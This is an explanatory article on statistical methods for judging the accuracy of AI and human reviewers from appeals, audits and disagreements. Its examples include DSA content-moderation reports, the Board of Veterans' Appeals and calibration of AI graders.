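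Sometimes the choice between two models doesn't depend on the missing labels. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) make no assumptions about how cases are selected for labeling. They show when the data can rule out an existing algorithm as one of the best available, judged by its accuracy for each of two groups and its fairness between them. In those cases, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

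An evaluator can sometimes tell which of two models is more accurate without knowing how accurate either one is. Suppose two models make the same decision on 950 of 1,000 cases. Those cases affect both models' accuracy equally, whatever the correct decisions are. Of the other 50 cases, 40 have reliable labels, and the second model is right on 30 of them. Even if the first model is right on all 10 unlabelled cases, it gets 20 of the 50 right and the second gets 30, so the second is more accurate on the 1,000 cases.

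## Comparing an AI reviewer with human reviewers

An organisation thinking of handing decisions to an AI reviewer usually has human reviewers already, so it can compare their overturn rate with the AI's. Both rates come from challenged decisions, and any resulting bias cancels out only if the people challenging decisions are as good at spotting the AI's mistakes as they are at spotting the human reviewers' mistakes.

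### The odds formula for two reviewers

For a single reviewer, the odds of reversal equal the odds of error multiplied by the challenge ratio, R. Dividing the AI's formula by the humans' gives

odds ratio of reversal = odds ratio of error × (R for the AI / R for humans)

Each odds ratio is the AI's odds divided by the humans'. The evaluator can see the one on the left and wants to know the first one on the right. Suppose the AI and the humans each decide 10,000 similar requests:

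| | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 400 (4%) | 800 (8%) |
| Wrong decisions that people challenge | 200 (50%) | 240 (30%) |
| Right decisions that people challenge | 192 (2%) | 276 (3%) |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 47% |
| R | 25 | 10 |

The AI makes about half as many mistakes as the human reviewers but loses a larger share of its challenges. Its odds of error are 0.48 times theirs and its R is 2.5 times theirs, so its odds of losing a challenge are 0.48 × 2.5 = 1.2 times theirs.

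In this example, the overturn rates would rank the two correctly only if the AI's R were less than 2.1 times the humans'. A difference that large occurred in baseball, where R was about 2.2 times as high for catchers as for pitchers, although both were contesting the same umpires' calls.

An evaluator who has only the overturn rates can calculate how large the AI's R must be, relative to the humans', for the AI to be more accurate. Overturn rates of 51% for the AI and 47% for the humans give an odds ratio of 1.2, so the AI is more accurate if its R is more than 1.2 times the humans'. A difference that small is easy to believe, so the four-point gap is very weak evidence about which is more accurate. If the AI's overturn rate had been 80%, its R would have to be more than 4.6 times the humans', which would be much harder to believe.

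Dividing reversals by all decisions works a little better here. It gives 2.0% for the AI and 2.4% for the humans, which ranks them correctly but hides most of the difference between them. If people had challenged more than 60% of the AI's mistakes instead of 50%, this measure would also have ranked them incorrectly.

### Whether people contest AI decisions more often

Most of the evidence on this question comes from surveys and experiments about what people say they would do, or how fair a decision seems to them. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found that people were slightly more likely, if there was any difference, to turn to the law over an algorithm's bad decision than over a human's. The direction wasn't consistent, since in a scenario about a rejected job application, 24.6% said they would sue over an AI's decision and 27.5% over a human's,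 according to *Sue an algorithm?*, a news story about the survey.

Even a clear answer from the survey wouldn't give an evaluator enough information. The survey asked about problematic decisions, so it bears on how often people challenge wrong ones, but R also depends on how often they challenge right ones. If people contested both kinds of AI decision twice as often, the AI's overturn rate wouldn't change.

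General attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether people will appeal its decisions. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) found that over 60% of participants in a laboratory experiment on redistributing money preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but participants still viewed the humans' decisions more favourably. Across eleven studies, *Thumbs Up or Down* found that consumers react less positively to good news from an algorithm than from a person, with a smaller difference for bad news. Nearly all appeals are against bad news, so a general dislike of algorithms may have little effect on them.

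The people who receive the decisions may also view AI differently than the public does. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. Welfare claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in the benefits system, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to trade accuracy for speed. A survey of the general public could therefore underestimate how many claimants would appeal.

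Attitudes also vary with the task. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, reports that people consider humans fairer at tasks that seem to need intuition or human skills. It also describes a 2018 study by Wang in which people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes when they believed an algorithm was responsible. If that holds for real decisions, people would challenge some of an AI's worst mistakes less often than the same mistakes by a person.

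Explanations can raise or lower R. Suppose the AI and the humans are each wrong in 6% of denials, but the AI's letters name the exact rule it applied, while the humans' letters use a standard phrase. Patients can check the AI's reasoning, so they might contest more of its mistakes and fewer of its correct denials. If that made R 20 for the AI and 10 for the humans, the overturn rates would be 56% and 39%, and the AI would look worse because its letters were clearer. A persuasive explanation of a mistaken denial would lower R, because fewer people would appeal the mistake.

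The appeal process can also affect the overturn rate. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West of social media users, in which 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, or expected no reply. An organisation that launches an AI reviewer together with a simple online appeal form may attract weaker challenges than it did with human reviewers and a paper form. That would lower the AI's overturn rate for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

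Organisations tend to give AI the routine cases and leave the difficult or expensive ones to staff. People are more willing to bring weak challenges when more money is at stake, so the staff's overturn rate may be lower for that reason alone. The difficulty of their cases may raise it.

Finally, appeal procedures may catch one reviewer's mistakes more reliably than the other's. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that existing procedures were built to catch human errors and biases. If they are worse at catching an AI's mistakes, more of those mistakes will go uncorrected on appeal, and the AI will look better than it is.

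### Error reporting under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish "indicators of accuracy" for automated content moderation. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. This is the share of all automated removals that Meta later reversed, whether or not anyone had challenged them. Meta calls it only a rough indicator, since "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

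Meta also breaks the rate down by language for Facebook posts. It ranges from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. The classifiers may be worse at Italian than at Slovenian, or Italian speakers may just complain more often.

The same report shows how much the mix of cases can matter. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Meta restored 786,034 items, or 35% of the number of complaints. The rates differ greatly between types of content:

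| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Complaints, as a share of removals | Restored, as a share of complaints | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
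| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |

(These shares are approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods.)

Nobody can calculate separate overturn rates for software and staff from these figures, because Meta does not report which of them made the removals that users complained about. Users won more often in the three categories where nearly all removals were automatic, but this doesn't establish that the software is less accurate than the staff, because the categories contain different kinds of posts from different kinds of users. When reversals are divided by all removals rather than by complaints, two of the mostly automated categories are at opposite ends of the table, with spam the lowest and nudity the highest.

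The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since introduced a standard template, which the largest platforms had to use for the second half of 2025. They must now state the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system. *Precision* is the share of removals that were correct, and *recall* is another name for sensitivity, here the share of offending content that the system caught. The template calls for a description of the platform's method but doesn't specify how to establish whether a removal was correct, so a platform could still rely on appeals.

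The template is little help in comparing AI with human reviewers. Platforms don't have to report the accuracy of their human reviewers, and they report the outcomes of complaints without separating automated decisions from human ones.

Some readers of these reports treat reversals as errors. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found that the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025, and called this rate the "closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN. YouTube also issued 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, so its rate may be low in large part because many of the complaints it received were weak.

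Davy explains in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that successful appeals can't be used to measure precision, because some people and groups are much more likely to appeal than others. Davy still sees a sign in the appeals data that wrongful removals increased at Meta in late 2024. Meta's removals and other actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, and the number of successful appeals more than doubled even though the total number of appeals stayed level.

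Davy also criticised Meta for not publishing its own estimates of precision. Meta has published them since late 2025. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide precision on Facebook at about 91% in the first half of 2026, so about 9% of removals were wrong. If Facebook's European removals in 2025 had the same precision, no more than 37% of wrong removals ended in a successful complaint, and R was about 5. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different years and regions.

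The 9% can also look much smaller with a different denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram was removed by mistake, but most of that content is posts that nobody tried to remove. None of these figures separates the software's mistakes from the staff's.

### Letting both decide the same cases

A direct comparison becomes possible when the AI and a human independently decide the same cases and someone checks every disagreement. In a yes-or-no case, exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 75 of those and the human in 45. Then

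difference in accuracy = (75 − 45) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points

The other 880 cases can't affect the difference in accuracy, because the AI and the human are either both right or both wrong in each one. They do affect each reviewer's accuracy. If both were right in all 880, the AI's accuracy would be 95.5% and the human's 92.5%. If both were wrong in half of them, the figures would be 51.5% and 48.5%. The AI leads by three points either way, and the evaluator has to check only 120 cases to find this.

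The lead could still be partly luck. If the AI wins b disagreements and the human wins c, out of n cases in total, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here it is 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points.

Dividing the disagreements by type shows what kind of mistakes each reviewer makes:

| Disagreement | Cases | AI right | Human right |
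|---|---|---|---|
| AI denies, human approves | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| AI approves, human denies | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The AI correctly denied 55 requests that the human approved, and wrongly approved 20 that the human denied, so it made 35 fewer wrongful approvals. But it wrongly denied 25 requests that the human approved, and correctly approved 20 that the human denied, so it made five more wrongful denials. An organisation that considers a wrongful denial more than seven times as bad as a wrongful approval should prefer the human, despite the AI's higher accuracy.

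The human must decide without seeing the AI's answer, and the checker shouldn't know which answer is whose, since an AI's reasons can sway a checker. Random mistakes by the checker make the difference look smaller. If the checker picked the wrong side in 10% of disagreements, a 3-point lead for the AI would look like 2.4 points. The evaluator also has to check all the disagreements or a random sample of them, because checking only the decisions people appeal would again limit ground truth to contested cases.

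When each case can have only one reviewer, assigning cases to the AI or a human by lottery gives both the same mix of cases. Their R values can still differ, as in the earlier example, where R was about 15 for reviewer A and 4 for reviewer B even though people followed the same rule with both. With a lottery, reversals as a share of all decisions are a better basis for comparison than overturn rates if people are equally likely to challenge either reviewer's mistakes. Identical letters that don't reveal who made the decision would help make challenges equally likely.

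### When only the positives are checked

Medical researchers often compare two screening tests in studies where they can't justify a biopsy for people who test negative on both. Schatzkin and co-authors showed in 1987 that researchers can still estimate the tests' relative sensitivity from such a study, and Pepe and Alonzo developed the approach further in 2001.

The same method works for an AI and a human who both screen 10,000 expense claims. Investigators check every claim that either of them flags, and find that 105 are improper:

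| | Improper claims flagged | Proper claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| By both | 60 | 50 |
| By the AI only | 30 | 150 |
| By the human only | 15 | 50 |
| By neither | unknown | unknown |

The AI flagged 90 improper claims and the human flagged 75. Each sensitivity is one of these numbers divided by the total number of improper claims, T, which nobody knows. But T cancels out of the ratio:

relative sensitivity = (90 / T) / (75 / T) = 90 / 75 = 1.2

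The AI catches 20% more improper claims than the human. If there were no improper claims that both missed, the AI's sensitivity is 86% and the human's is 71%. If both missed another 95, the sensitivities are 45% and 37.5%. The ratio is 1.2 in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 7.5.

The same calculation works for false alarms. The AI flagged 200 proper claims and the human 100, so the AI's false alarm rate is twice as high. Replacing the human with the AI would catch 15 more improper claims and raise 100 more false alarms. The company can decide whether that is worthwhile without knowing how many improper claims both missed.

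### Counting agreements as correct

An evaluator who has checked only the disagreements may be tempted to assume that both reviewers were right whenever they agreed. Medical researchers take the same shortcut in discrepancy analysis, mentioned earlier and also called *discrepant analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, send the disagreements to a third, better test, and accept the agreements as correct.

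In the example with 1,000 cases, this would put the AI's accuracy at 95.5%. If the AI and the human had made the same mistake in 80 of the 880 agreements, the true figure would be 87.5%. Shared mistakes are likely when both work from the same incomplete file.

The procedure also favours the AI. Before anyone checks the disagreements, the AI agrees with the human in 88% of cases. Because only the disagreements are checked, some of the AI's apparent mistakes may be reclassified as correct, but none of the agreements can be reclassified as mistakes, so the AI's score can't fall. Even if the third checker settled each of the 120 disagreements by tossing a coin, the AI would be judged correct in about 60 of them and its score would rise to about 94%.

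Checking only disputed cases is fine for comparing judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap AI judge that gives verdicts without explanations, with OpenAI's GPT-6. For part of the data, human reviewers checked every benchmark label that either judge disputed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. On JudgeBench, a test of whether a judge can pick the correct one of two answers, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with JEV on one. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 is the better judge on those tasks, but it doesn't establish how accurate either judge is, because the labels that both accepted could also be wrong.

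### Choosing cases on which humans disagree

Another mistake is to compare an AI with humans on cases selected because the humans disagreed. Suppose two people and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. When the two people disagree, one must be right and the other wrong, so their average score on those questions is 50%. The AI still scores 80%, because its answers weren't used to choose the questions, so it seems far better than the people even though all three are equally accurate.

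Testing an AI on appealed human decisions causes a similar problem. In the example at the start of this section, humans are wrong in 8% of all decisions but 47% of the challenged ones. An AI that was also wrong in 8% of cases, independently of the humans, would be right in 92% of the challenged cases, compared with 53% for the humans. A supplier could present this as a large improvement. In practice the gap would probably be smaller, because cases that are hard for people are often hard for an AI too.

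He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much this affects comparisons between AI judges and human raters in software engineering. They reanalysed three benchmarks, using the AI judge that had done best in each original study:

| Task | Items | Human raters per item | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Rating commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
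| Rating how readable code is | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The original studies had compared each AI's scores with a combined human score, such as the median. He and colleagues point out that it is unfair to compare this with the agreement between individual humans, because a median smooths out the raters' quirks and is easier to agree with. They therefore also compared each human with the median of the other humans.

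On code readability, the choice of human baseline reversed the result. Mistral Large's agreement with the median human rating was 0.28, higher than the humans' agreement with one another (0.23) but lower than a human's agreement with the median of the other humans (0.40). Across all items, the AI judges scored below this second, fairer baseline in all nine comparisons, although the difference for readability was not statistically significant.

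Choosing contested items affects the comparison even with a fairer baseline. Raters gave 4% of the Java summaries and 12% of the Python summaries three different scores for how well they covered the code's content. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median score was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the human baseline was close to zero, so GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 in both languages.

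To test whether selecting contested summaries could by itself produce such a lead, He and colleagues set aside one of the three human raters, picked out the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the third rater as if that person were the AI. That rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries against the same two raters. Its lead on contested summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than a person does.

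Each commit message had six raters, so the researchers could also use three to choose the contested messages and the other three to score them. GPT-4 had seemed much better than humans at judging how well contested messages explained the reason for a change, with agreement of 0.63 against 0.40. The fairer baseline cut its lead from 0.24 to 0.06, and separating the two groups of raters cut it to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small lead of 0.07 when compared with individual raters instead of a median.

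Selecting items on which everyone agrees creates the opposite bias. When all six raters give a message the same score, human agreement is 1 by construction, and no AI can beat it. He et al. tested this by having five raters choose the clear messages and scoring the sixth. Human agreement fell to 0.93 for describing a change and 0.76 for explaining why it was made, but GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both.

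They also tested two methods that combine several AI ratings, along with three newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agreed with the human medians more closely than the original judges did in at most four of the nine comparisons. CodeVisionary, one of the methods that combine ratings, scored above the human baseline on readability (0.52 against 0.40), and its lead was statistically significant in one of the checks. But these scores measure agreement with human raters, so an AI that detected a flaw all the raters had missed would score lower for it.

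## Adding a random audit of unchallenged decisions

Checking some of the unchallenged decisions is the most direct way to learn about them. In a *random audit*, auditors check decisions drawn at random, each with a known probability of selection, so the evaluator no longer has to guess how people choose what to challenge. Federal inspectors needed only 247 cases to estimate that 13.3% of Medicare Advantage denials were mistaken. An audit of this size can replace the assumptions about R if the auditors apply the right standard.

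### Combining the audit with the challenges

Let u be the share of unchallenged decisions that are wrong, as estimated from the audit. The error rate for all decisions is then

e = q × o + (1 − q) × u

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions. People challenge 500 of them and win 250 times, an overturn rate of 50%. Auditors check a random 400 of the other 9,500 and find 12 wrong, or 3%. That suggests about 285 mistakes among the unchallenged decisions. Adding the 250 overturned decisions gives a total of about 535 mistakes, or an error rate of about 5.35%.

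Only the audited part involves sampling, because every challenged decision got a verdict. The 95% margin of error is therefore

1.96 × (1 − q) × √(u × (1 − u) / n)

where n is the number of audited cases. Here it is 1.6 percentage points, so the error rate is probably between 3.8% and 6.9%. Without the audit, the bounds would be 2.5% and 97.5%.

The audit also lets us estimate R. People challenged 250 of about 535 wrong decisions (47%) and 250 of about 9,465 right ones (2.6%), so R is about 18.

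The challenges are still useful. If the evaluator ignored them and audited 400 decisions drawn from all 10,000, the margin would be 2.2 points, and reducing it to 1.6 would take about 770 audited cases. But combining the two sources makes sense only if the appeal body and the auditors mean the same thing by "wrong".

### How many cases to check

For a margin of d, the number of cases needed is about

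n = 1.96² × u × (1 − u) / d²

| Error rate | Margin of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,825 | 456 | 203 | 73 |
| 10% | 3,457 | 864 | 384 | 138 |
| 20% | 6,147 | 1,537 | 683 | 246 |

Halving the margin of error requires auditing four times as many cases. The total number of decisions barely affects how many are needed. At an error rate of 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points requires 435 audited cases if there are 9,500 decisions and 456 if there are ten million.

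The formula fails when auditors find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The evaluator can instead find the highest error rate, u, that would still leave a 5% chance of a sample with no errors. That chance is (1 − u)ⁿ for n cases, and it falls to 5% when u is about 3/n. If auditors check 50 approvals and find nothing wrong, up to about 6% of approvals could still be wrong. To support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 are wrong, auditors would need to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error, so plain random audits take a lot of work for the rare events that AI monitors look for.

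### Choosing which cases to draw

An evaluator who knows where mistakes are likely can check those cases at a higher rate. Suppose the model reported low confidence in 1,500 of the 9,500 unchallenged decisions, and the auditors check 200 from each group:

| Model's confidence | Unchallenged decisions | Audited | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,500 | 200 | 28 | 7.5 | 210 |
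| High | 8,000 | 200 | 2 | 40 | 80 |

The total is 290 wrong decisions, close to the earlier 285, but the margin of error for the overall error rate falls from 1.6 percentage points to 1.3. The weights come from inverse probability weighting, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the probabilities because the evaluator set them. Without the weights, the estimated error rate for unchallenged decisions would be 30 out of 400, and the overall error rate would be 9.6% instead of 5.4%.

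It is easy to put too many checks into the low-confidence group. If the auditors put 350 of their 400 checks there, they would find about 50 mistakes instead of 30, but the margin of error would grow to 2.3 points. Each of the 50 high-confidence cases they checked would then represent 160 others, so a single mistake among them would add 1.6 points to the estimate.

Every decision, including the favourable ones, also needs some chance of selection. Suppose the 10,000 decisions were 9,000 approvals and 1,000 denials, and all 500 challenges were against denials. A simple random sample of 400 unchallenged decisions would contain only about 21 denials. If three of those were wrong, the error rate for unchallenged denials could be from 3% to 36%. Drawing 200 approvals and 200 denials would narrow that range, but it would widen the margin of error for the overall error rate from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage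 points.

Auditors shouldn't replace sampled cases that are hard to check. Suppose they sample 400 decisions, can't find the files for 20, and find that 12 of the other 380 are wrong. The error rate in the sample is then between 3% and 8%, depending on how many of the 20 missing decisions were wrong. Substituting 20 easier cases would hide that uncertainty.

### Running the audit

Like the checkers of challenged decisions, the auditors should work blind from the original record. They also shouldn't know which decisions came from an AI. If the organisation uses both AI and human reviewers, it should draw the same kinds of case from each, mix them in one batch and apply one standard. Otherwise the AI may look worse only because auditors examined its decisions more closely. Comparisons also need larger samples. If both error rates are near 5%, estimating the difference to within 2 percentage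 points takes about 912 cases from each.

How often to repeat the audit depends on how quickly the error rate might change. Spreading 456 cases over a year gives 38 a month, which is enough for an annual figure but not for a monthly one. If the error rate stayed at 5%, auditors would find about two mistakes in an average month, but by chance they would find four or more in about one month out of eight. An annual figure is also reliable only if the reviewer stays the same all year. A software update can change every later decision, so the evaluator should start a new count after each update, preferably with a larger batch.

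### The audit at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An audit can follow most of this advice and still mislead. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from American veterans when the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refuses them disability payments or other benefits. Its judges are human, and a veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. For someone evaluating the Board, its judges are the reviewers and an appeal to the court is the challenge.

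The Board began measuring its accuracy in 1998. Staff lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of draft decisions, and when they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision was issued. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95% for more than a decade.

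Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested the programme in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. One of the colleagues, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office. A lottery chose the drafts for review, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way, and any later difference between them would be an effect of the review. The two groups did not differ appreciably in how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board or sent cases back. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, that the programme served to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

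The lack of effect doesn't by itself prove that the reviewers missed errors, because judges were free to ignore their memos. Appeals provide stronger evidence. Two members of the research team report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that when veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back three quarters of them.

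The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar contrast in later years and presented it to a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023). In fiscal 2022, the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under the current appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Yet the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed over the previous three years.

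The sample was large enough. The Board was drawing about 137 cases a month from its older appeals system and 164 from the current one, which gave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points each month and 1.5 over a year. But one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error counts for 2019 and 2020, so GAO couldn't verify the rates for those years.

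### How much selection can explain

The Board argued in its defence that the court sees an unusual set of cases. In *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024), the record of the same hearing, vice chairman Kenneth Arnold explains that the Board picks cases for review before anyone knows the result, so the sample includes both grants and denials. Veterans appeal only about 8% of decisions, mostly those in which the Board couldn't give them what they wanted. The department can't appeal (Congressional Research Service, *The Board of Veterans' Appeals*), so the court never reviews benefits that the Board granted by mistake.

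Arnold is right that the two rates shouldn't match, but selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court sends back 80% of those, it finds fault with 6.4% of all the Board's decisions. The reviewers put the error rate for 2022 at 8.1%. Both figures could be correct under a single standard only if veterans had appealed 79% of the faulty decisions, which would make R about 45, well above the estimates for baseball and insurance.

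The 2024 error rates from the audit and from appeals conflict. Hennings (2026), in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, reports that the reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, so at most 4.4% of decisions had one. Veterans appealed 8–9% of decisions that year, and Hennings, a former Board judge now at a law firm that represents veterans, says the court returns about 80% of those it reviews. Even at the 8% appeal rate, that means errors in about 6.4% of all decisions from appealed cases alone. An audit of all decisions would find a rate at least that high if the auditors and the court counted the same things as errors. The sampling margin of 0.7 points is too small to explain the difference, though the years don't match exactly because the court rules on decisions made earlier.

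### How much the standard explains

The reviewers and the court did count different things. The reviewers recorded only errors that the Board calls "undebatable", and a majority of the review team, along with its chief, had to agree on each one. The court also sends cases back when the Board hasn't adequately explained its decision, which makes up about three quarters of the court's stated reasons for doing so. SIEPR reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one sixth of the court's rate. Selection can't explain that difference, because both groups judged the same decisions.

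The reviewers also looked for mistakes that the court rarely sees. From 2020 to 2022, 31% of the errors they found in cases under the current system were improper remands, in which the Board needlessly returned a case to the office that first decided it. Veterans can't appeal those orders to the court.

The decisions that the reviewers passed allow a partial separation of the two explanations. If the reviewers had applied the court's standard perfectly, the court would have had no reason to send any of these decisions back, however carefully veterans chose their appeals. Suppose veterans appealed 8% of them, as in recent years. With three quarters of the appeals succeeding, at least 6% of the passed decisions fell short of the court's standard, and selection can't account for that 6%. It may or may not account for the rest of the gap between 6% and 75%:

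| Passed decisions that fell short of the court's standard | R |
|---|---|
| 6% | 47 |
| 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 1 |

In the top row, veterans appealed every faulty decision, and selection produced most of the court's high rate. In the bottom row, appealed decisions were no worse than the others, and the difference came entirely from differing standards. Nobody can tell which row is closest to the truth, because nobody has applied the court's standard to a random sample of decisions that veterans didn't appeal.

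### Which standard to use

The court's standard isn't necessarily the better one. Arnold testified that lawyers agree to send 78% of appeals back to the Board without a judge seeing them, and he compared these agreements to legal settlements. He described a veteran already receiving the full disability rate whose case the court sent back twice for more explanation, with no change in his benefits. Hennings cites Ridgway and Ames's (2018) study of remands for inadequate explanation, *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, as showing that the Board often reaches the same result with better-written reasons.

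Zachary Stolz, a lawyer at Hennings's firm, objected at the hearing that a case goes back this way only after the department's own lawyers agree that the Board made an error. He added that the law requires the Board to explain its decisions, so an inadequate explanation is a legal error. One congressman said something changed after 69% of remands. Arnold replied that this analysis counted changes made up to three years later, when the case might be quite different.

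With so little agreement about what counts as an error, the same court's records produced three very different figures for 2022:

| Who used it | Share of Board decisions upheld | What the figure leaves out or includes |
|---|---|---|
| The Board's chairman | at least 95% | Compares decisions upheld with those reversed outright, leaving out cases sent back |
| Stolz | about 27% | Adds cases that a judge at least partly sent back (411 upheld, about 1,120 not) |
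| The subcommittee's chairman | 5% | Apparently counts every appeal, including those settled by lawyers |

An audit can also be too harsh if it defines errors too broadly. GAO (2002) found that the Board's early accuracy measure counted formatting mistakes that would never have led the court to send a decision back. Without them, the accuracy rate for 2001 would have been 92%, higher than the Board had reported. VA now reports 94.02% accuracy for its initial claims, but that figure means little unless we know what VA counts as an error. According to MeriTalk, the department partly credits automation for recent improvements.

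The Board has since fixed some of the other problems. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a page that tracks its recommendations, records that in December 2024 the Board adopted a written procedure, had a second official certify the calculation, and began tracking whether judges correct the errors reviewers find. It also gave its "accuracy rate" a more modest name, the "quality assurance rate".

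A lenient audit could distort the evaluation of an AI reviewer just as much. Suppose the appeal body would have found 72 mistakes in the 400 unchallenged decisions where the auditors found 12. The overall error rate would then be 19.6% instead of 5.35%. The margin of 1.6 points would not reflect this difference, since it covers only random sampling error.

An evaluator can test for this by mixing unmarked challenged cases into the auditors' batch. If the appeal body reversed 30 of 60 such cases on the original record and the auditors fault only 5, the auditors are using a more lenient standard. The evaluator should then ask the appeal body to decide a random sample of the unchallenged cases that the auditors passed. Dividing the error rate the auditors find by 5/30 would be another guess, because they may not be equally lenient with unchallenged cases.

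## Measuring the accuracy of AI graders

An AI grader is a model that scores or passes work, such as a student's essay or another model's answers. A student whose essay it grades wants to know how often it makes mistakes. A developer who uses it to test a new model mostly wants the new model's true pass rate, and can tolerate many grading mistakes if there is a way to correct for them.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 7,000 right. The grader passes 90% of the correct answers and fails 80% of the incorrect ones:

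| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Incorrect answers | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,900 | 3,100 | 10,000 |

The grader is wrong about 1,300 answers, or 13%. The observed pass rate is still 69%, only one point below the true 70%, because the 700 wrong fails and 600 wrong passes happen to nearly cancel out. The same grader would pass 41% of the answers if only 30% were correct, and 86.5% if 95% were correct.

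A random audit can measure the grader's error rate, as it can for any other reviewer, but estimating the model's true pass rate takes a further step.

### Correcting the pass rate

For a grader, it is natural to treat a correct answer as the positive. Sensitivity is then the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The correction is

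true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70, or 70%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978, and it also corrects an audit for a checker's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI graders and work out its margin of error in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

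The formula requires a grader that does better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The evaluator must estimate these two rates from answers with correct human labels, and both rates must be the same in the test as in the labelled set. They will differ if, for example, the grader favours long answers and the test contains more of them. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting long and short answers separately when this happens.

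The labelled set can have a different share of correct answers from the test. In a simulation where the true pass rate was 50%, the correction stayed unbiased with as few as 25% or as many as 75% of the labelled answers correct.

Let p be the observed pass rate among n graded answers, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. If people have labelled m₁ correct answers and m₀ incorrect ones, the 95% margin of error is roughly

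1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ ) / (s + c − 1)

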